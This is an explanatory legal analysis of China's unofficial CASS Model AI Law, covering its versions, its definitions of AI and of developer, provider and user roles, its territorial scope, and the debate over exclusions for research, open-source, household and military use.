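# How the CASS Model AI Law defines AI, sets its scope and states its general principles

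## What the Model AI Law is and which version to read

The Model AI Law (人工智能示范法) is an unofficial draft of a national statute on artificial intelligence for China, and it has no legal force. A group of legal scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing, published the first version in August 2023 and has revised it three times since. English releases use the abbreviation MAIL, for Model Artificial Intelligence Law. Version 1.0 opens with a general principles chapter (总则) on the law's purpose, scope and basic standards, and closes with supplementary provisions (附则), which contain the definitions.

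The group wrote the model law because the State Council, China's cabinet, had announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law. Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* dates the announcement to May, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. McLellan, Leung and Qu's *Regulating AI in China* (2024) dates it to June and adds that two different groups responded. The draft came out of a research project on AI ethics review and regulation chaired by Zhou Hui, then deputy director of the CASS Cyber and Information Law Research Office. Wang Jun, one of the drafters, also gave a commercial reason, saying that consumers' distrust of AI holds the industry back and that clear obligations would improve the business environment.

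### What standing a scholars' draft has

*Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, divides Chinese law into four tiers, from highest to lowest: laws at the level of the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature; administrative regulations; departmental and local regulations; and normative documents. The Model AI Law belongs to none of these. Trivium China's *An artificial artificial intelligence law* (2023) calls it a hypothetical draft.

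When the government announces a law, one or more groups of scholars sometimes write a proposal. Webster and Zhou explain that some proposals go straight into legislative work and visibly influence the official draft that the NPC releases for comment. In other cases, the whole effort falters.

Privacy law shows that a scholars' draft can have little visible effect on the final law. A government office asked a team that included Zhou Hanhua, another CASS scholar, to work on a personal information law, and the team produced a draft in 2005. Official drafting then stalled for years. By the time the government resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that the old draft was no longer suitable. Little of its content is visible in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021. That draft had begun with an official request, while Zhou Hui's group offered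 the Model AI Law only as a reference for legislative work.

MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that the drafters of version 2.0, who came from 20 academies and universities and one company, included government advisers on AI legislation. Their involvement gives the group access to the legislative process, but it does not mean the government has adopted the draft.

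The CASS Model AI Law is easily confused with the Scholars' Draft (学者建议稿), a separate proposal by a group that includes Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) dates that proposal to 16 March 2024 and notes that it has not been enacted. According to a note accompanying the English translation, Zhang and Yang, in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, it would allow the use of copyrighted material for training models in most cases and protect intellectual property in content that people create with AI. The CASS text is labelled an "expert draft" (专家建议稿), but Webster called it a "scholars' draft" in 2023, before the other proposal existed. An undated reference to "the scholars'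 draft of China's AI law" could therefore mean either text.

Wang and colleagues describe the Model AI Law as more centralised and precautionary than the Scholars' Draft, which they describe as more flexible, with tiers of risk management. All five of their names, one in a shorter form, also appear among the creators of version 3.0 of the Model AI Law. The two camps also talk to each other. Zhou Hui, Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun all contributed to a law journal symposium, Yang (杨), Zhang (张) and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法*. Its editors wrote in the introduction that most academics now favoured faster AI legislation, but that the aims, structure and specific rules remained in serious dispute.

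### The four versions

Version 1.0 appeared in mid-August 2023, in the same week that China's rules on generative AI took effect. Trivium China dates the release to that Tuesday, the 15th, while Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft).”* gives the 16th. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) contains an English translation of the complete text, with the Chinese original underneath. Concordia AI organised the translation, and DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, did not edit it for accuracy.

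Version 1.1 followed within weeks, on 7 September 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a notice from the international law firm Akin Gump, describes an update that addresses safety and how to allocate responsibilities, obligations and legal liability. The notice summarizes the draft in one paragraph without quoting it, so it doesn't show which articles changed.

The revision to 2.0 was larger. The drafters presented it on 16 April 2024 at a conference that CASS hosted with the Internet Society of China and several universities. According to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), the new material covers open-source AI and intellectual property, including training data, the protection of AI output and how to identify infringement. Qiheng Chen, a contributor to Webster and Zhou's forum, had complained in 2023 that 1.0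 did not treat open-source models separately. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) highlights the clearer separation of permits from registration, which is meant to keep compliance burdens from unsettling the industry's business expectations. Version 2.0 is available as a Chinese PDF on Zenodo, an open research repository, under the title *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024). The drafters also planned English, French and Spanish translations.

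Version 3.0 bears the date 28 June 2025. Its Zenodo record, Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, lists 30 creators and an English PDF. The stated additions are substantial:

- a "safe harbor" from liability for generative AI
- tax incentives and other support for small and medium-sized firms
- protection for whistleblowers
- clauses on the rights of end users
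- a procedure for checking whether new and existing legal rules still suit the technology

The record gives the general aim of balancing innovation with accountability, but no single event that prompted the revision. It describes 3.0 as the "second iteration", apparently left over from the record for 2.0, so the version number and date are more reliable for citing the draft.

Version 3.0 is the one to read for what the group now proposes. For exact wording in both languages, 1.0 is by far the most convenient, and most of the English commentary concerns it. A statement that "Article 2 of the Model AI Law" covers some activity refers to 1.0, and nobody should attribute it to 2.0 or 3.0 without checking the PDF of that version.

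### How version 1.0 is laid out

Version 1.0 has 73 articles in seven chapters.

| Chapter | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–14 | General principles: purpose, scope, principles, responsible authorities |
| 2 | 15–22 | Support and promotion of AI |
| 3 | 23–32 | Management system: the negative list and permits |
| 4 | 33–50 | Obligations of developers and providers |
| 5 | 51–60 | Governance: the regulator's powers and tools |
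| 6 | 61–70 | Legal liability |
| 7 | 71–73 | Supplementary provisions: definitions, start date, publication of the negative list |

Article 2, in Chapter 1, applies the law to the development, provision and use of AI, and nearly every principle after it repeats those three terms. But the law doesn't define AI, developer, provider or user until Article 71, in Chapter 7. A first-time reader therefore needs to consult Article 71 while reading Articles 1 to 14.

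Confirming whether later versions keep this arrangement requires checking their PDFs. The Zenodo description of 2.0 lists principles, support for innovation, the negative list, obligations and liability, which is close to the order of 1.0. The description of 3.0 starts from a similar core and adds the new material. Neither gives article numbers or the location of the definitions. With that much added, "Article 71" probably no longer refers to the same provision.

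Some cross-references are wrong even within version 1.0. Article 63 punishes people who work without a permit "in violation of Article 32", but the permit requirement is in Article 24, and Article 32 is about the public's right to ask the regulator for clarification. Article 61 sets penalties for breaches of Articles 34 to 51, but the chapter on obligations runs from Article 33 to Article 50. Read literally, Article 61 would omit the safety testing duty in Article 33 and cover Article 51, which lists the regulator's own tasks. These errors are in both the Chinese and the English, and are probably left over from earlier drafts.

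Under Chapter 3, AI products and services on a "negative list" (负面清单) would need a government permit before anyone develops or releases them, while those off the list would need only filing (备案). To file, a provider registers information such as the product's name, its field of use and a safety self-assessment within 10 working days of starting to offer it. The draft does not include the list. The national AI regulator would draw it up based on how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it. The list would not ban anything outright, but Mingli Shi, another contributor to Webster and Zhou's forum, warned that a long or vague one could still hold the technology back.

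### One Chinese word for safety and security

The word 安全 (*ānquán*) covers both safety and security. It can refer to a system that does not cause accidents, a network that resists attackers, or a state free from threats. The translators of version 1.0 explain that they used "security" where the matter seemed to be cybersecurity, data security or social stability, "safety" where it seemed closer to AI safety in the sense scientists use internationally, and "safety/security" where both seemed intended.

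These rules are sensible, but each application of them is an interpretation. Article 1 uses 安全 twice in one sentence. The English translates it first as national "security" and then as the "safe" development of AI, which hides the link between the two. The effect is more serious for procedures. The English translates 安全评估 as "security assessment" in Article 26, "safety/security evaluation" in Article 39 and "safety/security assessments" in Article 50. A compliance officer working from the English could reasonably conclude that these were different exercises, although the Chinese uses the same term in all three articles.

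The English translation also omits the second paragraph of Article 64, under which the regulator would cancel the filing of certain providers, for instance after an order to close their website. (That paragraph contains another faulty cross-reference, citing Article 42 instead of Article 49.) For both reasons, the Chinese text should settle any doubt about what 1.0 provides.

### Official legislation in late 2026

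China still has no national AI law, Caixin (财新) reported on 4 November 2026 in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, told a press conference that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation while advancing narrower laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

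Similar promises go back three years. The State Council's 2024 plan called for sending a draft AI law to the NPC Standing Committee that year, according to Akin Gump, though the draft was not public. Official language later shifted to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) reports that many observers interpreted this as a pause.

Legislative activity picked up again in 2026. Legal Daily (法治日报), in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), quotes two plans released on 11 May. The State Council's plan calls for faster "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. Under the NPC Standing Committee's more cautious plan, the bodies concerned should proceed with research and drafting, and the committee will schedule a review as circumstances allow. On 31 July the NDRC said it would speed up the legislative process for a law named the "Artificial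 Intelligence Law", according to IT Home (IT之家) in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Local governments have meanwhile been writing their own AI rules, which Outlook (瞭望), in its October article *AI立法地方探路* (2026), treats as exploratory work for later regulation.

Not all CASS scholars want a single statute soon. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, told Legal Daily that China's path is to legislate field by field first and write a unified law once conditions are ripe. One of his reasons, which applies directly to a text like the Model AI Law, is that a statute that tries to cover everything may end up as empty principles.

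There is no evidence so far that any official text draws on the Model AI Law. Neither Caixin nor Legal Daily reports a published bill whose wording could be compared with it, and the official statements they quote don't mention any scholars' proposal. The number of drafts is also growing, as Caixin lists another, from Zhejiang University, in October 2026. Shared vocabulary would be weak evidence of influence. Zhi, setting out priorities for the next few years, refers to the responsibilities of developers, providers and users, the same three roles as in Article 71, but the Scholars' Draft uses them too. A negative list in the eventual bill would be a better sign of influence.

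## Deciding what counts as AI and who is a developer, provider or user

A company that wants to know its duties under version 1.0 has to start with the four definitions in Article 71. The law applies only if the company's software is AI. Its duties then depend mostly on its role, because Chapter 4 puts obligations on developers and providers but none on users.

### What makes something AI

Article 71, in DigiChina's bilingual text, defines AI as an automated system that operates with a degree of autonomy, serves particular goals, and can influence a physical or virtual environment through prediction, recommendation, decision-making, "etc." Under the definition, such a system includes data, features (the measured attributes a model takes as input), models, the interfaces through which a company offers the service, devices, "etc."

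These conditions are easy to meet. The draft sets no minimum for autonomy, and a recommendation is enough to count as influence, so software that scores loan applications is AI even when a bank employee makes the final decision. A thermostat on a timer arguably qualifies too, since it runs unattended, serves a goal and controls when a room is heated. A regulator could argue that following a timetable isn't autonomy, but nothing in Article 71 helps to distinguish the two.

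The list of components may describe the parts of a system, in which case a dataset on its own is not AI. Or each part may count as AI, so that a company selling only labelled data supplies AI. The narrower reading fits the grammar better, because the list qualifies "automated system". The choice matters less because anyone who sells "relevant technical support" for AI is a provider under either reading. That phrase probably also covers companies that rent out computing power, which is not on the list.

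In the English translation, the last item is "embedded terminal devices", which sounds like chips inside a larger system. The Chinese (所嵌入的终端设备) means the devices the AI is embedded in, such as a car or a delivery robot. Wang and colleagues, whose working definition of AI is very close to Article 71, use the more accurate phrase "AI-embedded end devices".

### How the EU definition differs

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation of June 2024, shares many of the same elements in its definition. The table compares Article 71 with Article 3(1) of the Act, taken from *Definitions*, INNOQ's online edition of the article.

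| Element | Model AI Law 1.0 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic category | Automated system | Machine-based system |
| Autonomy | "A degree of" autonomy | "Varying levels of" autonomy |
| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | The system may adapt after deployment |
| Goal | Particular goals | Explicit or implicit objectives |
| Inference | Not mentioned | The system infers from its input how to generate outputs |
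| Outputs | Prediction, recommendation, decision-making "etc." | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, as examples |
| Effect | Can influence a physical or virtual environment | The same |
| Components | Data, features, models, interfaces, devices "etc." | No list |

The biggest difference is that the EU definition requires a system to infer, while Article 71 relies on "a degree of autonomy" to exclude simple automation. The thermostat follows a rule that a person wrote in full, so it infers nothing and falls outside the EU definition. Adaptiveness makes very little difference, because under the EU definition a system "may" adapt but doesn't have to. A model that stays fixed after release is therefore still AI.

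Timing probably explains the gaps. Wang and colleagues trace the EU definition to one from the OECD, which revised its wording in November 2023, three months after version 1.0 of the Model Law appeared. Article 71 closely resembles the OECD's earlier text from 2019, which listed predictions, recommendations and decisions made for a given set of objectives but did not mention content or inference.

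### General-purpose and generative models

The phrase "particular goals" (特定的目标) doesn't fit chatbots well. A company that releases a large language model doesn't know whether customers will use it to draft contracts or write poems, so it could argue that the model serves no particular goal. The EU avoids this problem by accepting implicit objectives and by defining "general-purpose AI model" separately. Wang and colleagues avoid it by writing "specific or general purposes".

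The company's argument is hard to defend given the rest of version 1.0. Article 17 promotes innovation in foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt to many tasks, and Article 43 imposes special duties on the people who develop them. Neither provision would make sense if such models were not AI. The phrase can also be read loosely enough to cover the company's model, since each customer supplies a particular goal when using it.

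It is similarly unclear from Article 71 alone whether the definition covers content generation, because the article does not name content as an output. Its "etc." (等) leaves room for it, though, and other articles regulate it. Article 14 forbids generating certain kinds of content, and Article 35 requires providers to label synthetic content. Generative models are therefore inside the definition, but readers need these other articles to be sure. Adding "general" and "content" to Article 71 would have resolved both doubts.

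### Whether the definition should cover technical components

Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law proposed another approach in the 2024 symposium by Yang and colleagues. Han objects that the textbook idea of AI, the simulation of intelligent human behaviour by computer, would cover many ordinary automated systems. Han would instead define AI by purpose, behaviour and use together, as technology that simulates intelligent human behaviour, for a specialised or general purpose, in order to predict, advise, decide or generate content. Han doesn't direct the objection at Article 71, but it applies more strongly there because the draft's own definition starts from "automated system".

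Han also argues that a law can govern only what people do, and so should regulate the development, provision and use of AI products and services, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. Han thinks that regulating the technology itself, or breaking AI down into data, algorithms and computing power, would defeat the purpose of an AI law and blur its boundary with internet law. On this view, the list of components in Article 71 is a mistake.

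Some of this criticism is less damaging than it seems, because Article 2 of the draft already regulates activities and the component list doesn't change that. Han's own test is also hard to apply to software that predicts the shape of proteins. No human can do that task unaided, so it is unclear whether the software simulates human behaviour.

Naming the parts is also useful in practice, because harm can begin long before there is a product. If the people labelling a set of CVs mark women down, the bias is already in the data, and Article 37 requires developers to act at that stage. Han wants the law to cover AI at every stage from source to end use, which is easier when the definition plainly includes models and data. A supplier then can't avoid the law by selling a model without an app around it.

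The burden falls on small suppliers, since the filing duty in version 1.0 applies however trivial the product. Zhou Hui writes in the same symposium that under version 2.0, outside the negative list, only providers with more than a certain number of users would file. A threshold like that makes a broad definition much less harmful.

### The three roles

The definition of developer (研发者) is narrower in the Chinese text than in the English translation. In the Chinese, a developer is a person or organisation that "engages only in" (仅从事) research and development, such as designing algorithms, labelling data, training models, and testing and deployment. In the English, the term "refers only to" those who conduct such activities. An English reader would conclude that a company that trains a model and sells it is both a developer and a provider. Under the Chinese text, that company is not a developer,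 because it does more than research and development.

The drafters seem to have meant this. Zhou Hui uses the same character (仅) when he explains that people who only do research and development would not have to file. Readers who know the EU Act may also misread the word "deployment". Under that Act, a "deployer" uses an AI system under their own authority, while Article 71 of the Model Law treats deployment as part of a developer's work.

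A person or organisation can become a provider (提供者) in either of two ways:

- by supplying AI, or technical support for it, for a commercial purpose, even to a single business customer
- by supplying AI, or technical support for it, to the public, whether or not there is a commercial purpose

Supply that is neither commercial nor public, such as one university lending a model to another for joint research, falls outside both. So does a system that an organisation builds for itself. A bank that trains its own credit-scoring model and uses it on loan applicants does more than research, so it isn't a developer. It supplies the model to nobody, so it is hard to call it a provider. It is only a user, and the obligations in Chapter 4 don't apply to it. The EU Act closes this gap by defining "provider" to include anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, which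 covers a company's own use.

A user (使用者) is a person or organisation that uses AI according to its capabilities and purpose. (The English translation has "nature" for 性能, which means performance or capability.) Under Version 1.0, a hospital and a teenager can both be users, whereas the EU's term "deployer" excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional reasons. Read strictly, the Model Law's definition excludes anyone who uses a tool against its purpose, such as a fraudster using a voice-cloning program made for dubbing films.

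That oddity matters little while users have so few duties, but it would matter more under Zheng Zhifeng's (2025) proposal in *人工智能使用者的立法定位及其三维规制*, which would require users to use AI reasonably, manage its risks, supervise it and pass on information. Zheng identifies users by the act of using AI, and points out that a user can become a developer or provider, as a shop would if it adapted a chatbot for its own staff and later offered it to customers.

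### Foundation models

Version 1.0 does not define "foundation model" (基础模型), although Article 43 places some of the law's most demanding duties on foundation model developers. They must set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and publish a social responsibility report every year. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can't tell from the text whether it needs such a body. The EU, by comparison, defines a general-purpose model by its training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, its generality and its ability to perform many different tasks.

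Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, recommends in the symposium that a Chinese law define the concept with regard to use, technical capability and number of users. Putting a number in the definition has risks. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) criticise this threshold as rigid because distillation, a way of compressing models, can preserve high performance with less computation. This is a good argument against a fixed number, but it hardly justifies leaving the term undefined.

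The word "only" also creates a problem for Article 43, which forbids foundation model developers to abuse a dominant market position and requires them to stop serving developers and providers who seriously break the law. An organisation that did nothing but research would have no market position to abuse and no services to withdraw. The article therefore works only if "foundation model developer" is a separate term that includes companies selling their own models.

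### A CV-screening tool

In a hypothetical case involving all the roles, a firm in Singapore trains a model that scores CVs and licenses it to a recruitment platform in Shenzhen. An employer uses the platform's scoring tool and rejects an applicant because of her low ranking.

The Singapore firm is a provider because it licenses the model for money, although it looks like a developer, since training the model is its main work. The scope clause determines whether the law applies to a firm in Singapore. The platform is also a provider, because it sells scoring to employers, and it is arguably a user of the Singapore firm's model. Nothing in Article 71 prevents a company from being both. The employer is a user.

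This leaves the chain without a developer. Article 37 requires developers to prevent harmful bias while they process training data and design the model, and providers to prevent it by managing input data and results. Under a literal reading, nobody has to check the training data, even though an applicant's job may depend on it. A sensible court would hold a provider that trained its own model to both duties, but it would have to read the definition of developer more broadly than it is written.

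The applicant's position is worse. Liu and Ma say that users of generative AI exercise control by entering instructions, adjusting settings and choosing where to apply the tool. She does none of this; the employer uses the scoring tool on her. If the platform also offered a chatbot to help her write her CV, she would be a user of the chatbot but not of the scoring tool.

Article 66, on compensation, makes it difficult to argue that she counts as a user of AI because the platform she uses runs on it. The article refers to losses suffered by users "or affected individuals or organizations", so the drafters evidently thought of affected people as a separate group, though they didn't define it. As an affected person she could claim damages under Article 66, but Article 36 gives the right to demand an explanation only to users. China's existing Personal Information Protection Law may help her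 more. As Liu and Ma explain, it lets an individual ask for an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their rights, and she would not need to be a user of the system.

Suppose a university laboratory trains a similar model and posts its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, on a public website for free. The laboratory probably stops being a developer and becomes a provider on the day it posts them. In the Chinese text, non-commercial providers include anyone who supplies AI to the public, and Article 71 lists models as part of AI. The English translation adds the word "services", describing these providers as people who supply "AI services" to the public. That wording suggests the laboratory may not be a provider, because a downloadable file is not obviously a service.

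### The definitions after version 1.0

Akin Gump's notice on version 1.1 mentions no new role. Zhou Hui says version 2.0 keeps the same three roles, which he separates by type of activity, and adds special duties for state bodies and platform operators when they provide or use AI. Wang and colleagues also list these added duties.

These duties apply in addition to those of the three roles. The Shenzhen platform could owe them because it is a platform operator as well as a provider. A government office that used the scoring tool to hire clerks would also owe them, even though it is only a user. This is a change from version 1.0. Zhou also describes reduced liability, under certain conditions, for those who supply AI free and as open source. That would reduce the laboratory's liability without changing its role.

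The drafters first released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025). Liu and Ma quote its definition of user, which matches version 1.0 character for character. They do not quote its definitions of AI, developer or provider, which may have changed. Wang and colleagues, who also worked on 3.0, include "specific or general purposes" in their working definition. This phrase may reflect the group's later thinking, but they present the definition as their own, not as a quotation from the draft.

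Version 3.0 keeps the same definition of user, which limits how much it can help the rejected applicant. The record by Zhou and colleagues mentions clauses on "end-user rights", but an end user is still someone who uses the system. Those clauses don't cover the applicant unless they also name the people on whom others use AI.

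## Deciding whether the law reaches an activity

Once a company knows that its software is AI and what its own role is, it has to check whether the law applies to its activities. Article 2 of version 1.0 sets one test for activities in China and another for activities abroad.

### The two tests in Article 2

In DigiChina's translation, the first paragraph applies the law to the research and development, provision, use and regulation of AI within China's borders. Under this paragraph, only the location of the activity matters. If a French company trains a model in its Shanghai office, the law covers the training even if the company sells the model only in France.

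The second paragraph covers the research and development, provision and use of AI outside China if they "affect or may affect" the country's national security, its public interests, or the legitimate rights and interests of its individuals or organisations. This is effects-based jurisdiction, in which a state applies its law to conduct abroad because of its consequences at home. The paragraph leaves out regulation, presumably because China can't direct another country's regulators.

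Companies in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan probably come under the second test. The usual term for "within the borders" in Chinese statutes, 境内, means mainland China only, according to a translator's note to Zhang and Yang's Scholars' Draft.

### How wide "may affect" is

Because Article 2 uses the word "may", nobody has to show an actual effect. The possible effect doesn't have to be serious, likely or intended, and a firm can come under the law without having any Chinese customers. For example, if a laboratory in Canada releases a model that is good at finding flaws in banking software, somebody could use it against a Chinese bank, so the release may affect China's national security.

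The phrase "legitimate rights and interests" sets some limit, since it should exclude a Chinese company that merely loses sales to a better foreign product. National security and public interests have no similar qualification.

Two other laws use narrower tests. The EU AI Act can apply to a foreign firm with no office or sales in the Union if somebody uses the system's output there. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, a comparison of EU, US and Chinese rules, lists this among several links that bring a system under the Act. China's own Personal Information Protection Law, in Article 3, covers the handling of personal information abroad if it concerns people in China and the purpose is to offer them products or services or to assess their behaviour. (Other laws and regulations can add further cases.)

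For example, Article 2 arguably covers a New York fund that uses AI to trade shares in Chinese companies, because its trades can move prices, which may affect Chinese investors. An output test would not cover the fund, because it uses the output in New York. The privacy law would not apply either, because the fund handles no personal information.

The wide test has support among both groups of drafters. In the symposium by Yang and colleagues, Han argues that the law should cover anything that may affect Chinese interests, because the uses and consequences of AI cross borders. Yang wants the same rule in order to protect national sovereignty. Both worked on the Scholars' Draft, whose Article 2 has almost identical wording. In *人工智能立法* (2024), a comparison with EU legislation, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei list incomplete jurisdiction among five problems in existing Chinese AI law, but they recommend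 "fair and inclusive" rules and international cooperation as the remedy.

Han also cites the EU's output test as a precedent. The test is a good precedent for giving the law some reach abroad, but a weak one for "may affect". A firm can usually find out where its customers use its output, but not so easily whether its work might one day affect somebody's interests in China. In practice, the law's reach would depend on which firms the regulator chose to pursue.

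### What a foreign firm would have to do

Under Article 41, foreign developers and providers that come under the second test must set up an office or appoint a representative in China to handle AI matters, and give the regulator the contact details. There is no exception for small firms or for those with few Chinese customers. Foreign users don't need a representative, so the New York fund would not have to appoint one if it bought its trading software from somebody else.

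Article 52 requires a security review of any development or provision of AI that "may impact" national security, and the reviewers' decision is final. That threshold is practically the same as the one in Article 2, so a foreign developer that comes under the law on national security grounds would always meet the condition for a review.

A foreign company couldn't itself hold a permit for products on the negative list. Article 25 allows only legal persons established in China to apply, and the main person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. The article doesn't restrict foreign ownership, so a foreign company could apply through a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese citizen in charge.

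Article 24 requires a permit before research and development as well as before release, which causes a problem when combined with Article 2. Read literally, the two articles mean that a foreign company developing a listed product in its own country would break Chinese law if the work might affect China, and it would have no way to get a permit in its own name. It is hard to believe that the drafters intended this, but nothing in the chapter on permits limits the requirement to work done in China.

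Article 59 gives the regulator its most practical power over foreign firms. If an organisation or individual abroad infringes the rights of Chinese citizens, or harms national security or public interests, the regulator can name them publicly and restrict or ban their AI activities in China. The power applies only where there is actual infringement or harm, so a firm can be subject to the law without being at risk of a ban. The English text calls the list of these organisations and individuals a "Negative List", the same name it uses for the list of products and services in Article 23.

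Article 60 is aimed at governments. If a country or region discriminates against China in AI research, investment or trade, China can respond in kind.

The Scholars' Draft places fewer requirements on foreign firms, though its scope clause is just as wide. It contains no duty to appoint a representative and no citizenship condition for licences. Article 49 refers foreign investors to existing rules on foreign investment. Article 79 allows countermeasures against countries and regions but has no equivalent of the blacklist for individual firms.

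### The Singapore firm

The law covers the Singapore firm in the CV-screening example, which licenses its scoring model to a platform in Shenzhen, whether the model runs on the platform's servers or in Singapore. If the firm installs the model on the platform's servers, it arguably provides AI within China and meets the first test. If the model stays on servers in Singapore and the platform sends CVs there, the firm can argue that it operates entirely abroad. The second test then applies, because a low score may affect an applicant's right to equal treatment when she looks for work.

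Article 41 requires a representative only from firms under the second paragraph of Article 2. The firm would probably need one even if it also came under the first paragraph, because it trained the model in Singapore, and that training is development abroad that may affect people in China. Article 2 applies to each activity separately, so the same firm can come under both paragraphs.

The firm would therefore appoint a representative and file its product. If the regulator put CV scoring on the negative list, the firm would need a Chinese subsidiary to apply for the permit, and the regulator might also demand a second permit for the training in Singapore. The platform and the employer are simpler cases because they provide and use the tool in China.

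The firm would also have to deal with privacy law, because CVs contain personal information. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer who contributed to Webster and Zhou's forum, warned that overlapping filings and security assessments would make compliance harder and that the two laws divide responsibility between companies differently.

### No general exemptions in version 1.0

Version 1.0 has no clause that exempts a whole class of activity from the law. Article 55 provides for a list of minor violations that would not lead to penalties, and Article 56 sets up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with reduced liability. A company that benefits from either article is still subject to the law.

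The armed forces are not exempt either. Article 12 makes a National AI Office responsible for AI and directs "military-related departments" to cooperate with it and do related work within their own responsibilities. This gives the military a role in administering the law, but the article does not specify whether an army laboratory would have to send its safety reports to a civilian office.

Without exemptions, version 1.0 may be stricter than China's existing rules. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reports on an article in *Science* that lists exemptions for research and open-source models as features of China's current system. Kazeeva describes these exemptions as presumptive and says that Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan are among the article's co-authors.

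### Han's case for four exclusions

Han argues that an AI law needs to state what it leaves out as well as what it covers, and proposes four exclusions. The Scholars' Draft, which Han helped to write, has a clause for each.

| Activity | Scholars' Draft | Model AI Law 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure research | Article 95 excludes scientific research on AI | Article 2 covers research and development |
| Free open-source provision | Article 95 excludes free and open-source AI | No exclusion; Article 16 encourages open-source platforms and communities |
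| Personal or household use | Article 95 excludes a natural person's use for personal or family affairs | Article 2 covers all use |
| Military use | Article 95 leaves the rules to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces | No exclusion; Article 12 gives military departments a role |

Han worries that covering research would force large numbers of university laboratories to carry out risk assessments and meet data quality rules, which would slow science down. Han would regulate development only when its purpose is to supply a product or service that reaches third parties or the public. The Model AI Law uses 研发, which covers both research and development, while Han and the Scholars' Draft use 开发, which means development alone.

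This exclusion doesn't fit well with Han's wish to cover every stage of AI, which leads Han to reject the EU's focus on systems placed on the market or put into service. Han's own test is a kind of market test, because whether a laboratory is exempt depends on where its results end up. The exclusion also conflicts with the negative list. Under 1.0, some research is dangerous enough to need a permit before it starts, but a laboratory that did such research without planning a product would fall outside Han's law.

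Han's reasons for excluding free open-source provision are that people who release a model openly can't effectively control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage an ecosystem the AI industry relies on. The lack of control can also be a reason for caution. Kazeeva cites researchers who think that open release of highly capable models will help attackers more than defenders, and others who answer that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Kazeeva also notes that free release brings companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek faster commercialisation and recognition abroad, so the exclusion would cover some of the most important models in China.

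The Scholars' Draft doesn't fully settle whether it covers large open-source models. Article 50 treats foundation models above a certain size as "critical AI" with extra duties, but Article 95 exempts free open-source AI from the law, with no exception for large models. Article 90 then protects providers of open-source foundation models from joint liability for what others build on them. Those providers would hardly need that protection if the law already exempted them. The best explanation is that Article 90 is for open-source models that somebody charges for.

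The case for excluding household use is easier to make. Han points out that Article 72 of the Personal Information Protection Law already exempts personal and family affairs, and that the EU AI Act leaves out personal, non-professional use. Han thinks the Civil Code is enough to cover people who run smart home devices or adapt models to their own tastes. An AI law should deal with relationships in which one side has much more technical power. Adding this exclusion to version 1.0 would change little, because users have so few duties under that version.

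Han argues that the law should exclude military use and leave it to other rules, because the armed forces can't meet all the duties of a civilian law and certainly can't report to a civilian regulator or accept its supervision. Of the four exclusions, the absence of this one from 1.0 is the hardest to defend, since Article 12 shows that the drafters had the military in mind.

### Open source after version 1.0

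In 2023, Qiheng Chen criticized version 1.0 of the model law in Webster and Zhou's forum, saying that open-source models may come from researchers who can't afford continuous compliance. Chen also thought these models were important for spreading knowledge and putting competitive pressure on dominant firms, which usually keep their best models private.

Zhou Hui says version 2.0 responded with lighter liability for supplying open-source AI for free and with special compliance guidelines. Kazeeva says version 3.0 kept the open-source provisions of 2.0 and changed only their article numbers.

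In 3.0 the liability rule is Article 83, which has two parts:

- Those who supply "certain code modules" for AI development, free and as open source, bear no legal liability if they clearly disclose what the modules do and what the risks are.
- Those who supply AI free and as open source may have their liability reduced or waived if they can show that they have a compliance framework that meets national standards and have taken matching safety measures.

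Kazeeva points out that the draft doesn't explain which code modules qualify or how much liability can be reduced. The second part is also expensive to use because it requires a compliance framework. A company like Alibaba has staff who can build one, but most of the researchers Chen was worried about don't.

Version 3.0 adds a definition of open-source AI in Article 90. To meet it, the supplier must release the system to the public under an open-source licence, with core elements such as the model's weights. Depending on the technology, the supplier must also provide suitably disclosed training data, a full description of the parameters, or safety documents. Another new rule, Article 21, lets developers of open-source foundation models train on lawfully obtained copyrighted works without permission or payment, unless the owner has expressly refused. This appears to be the fair-use proposal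 in MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025).

### Outside the law, or inside it with lighter liability

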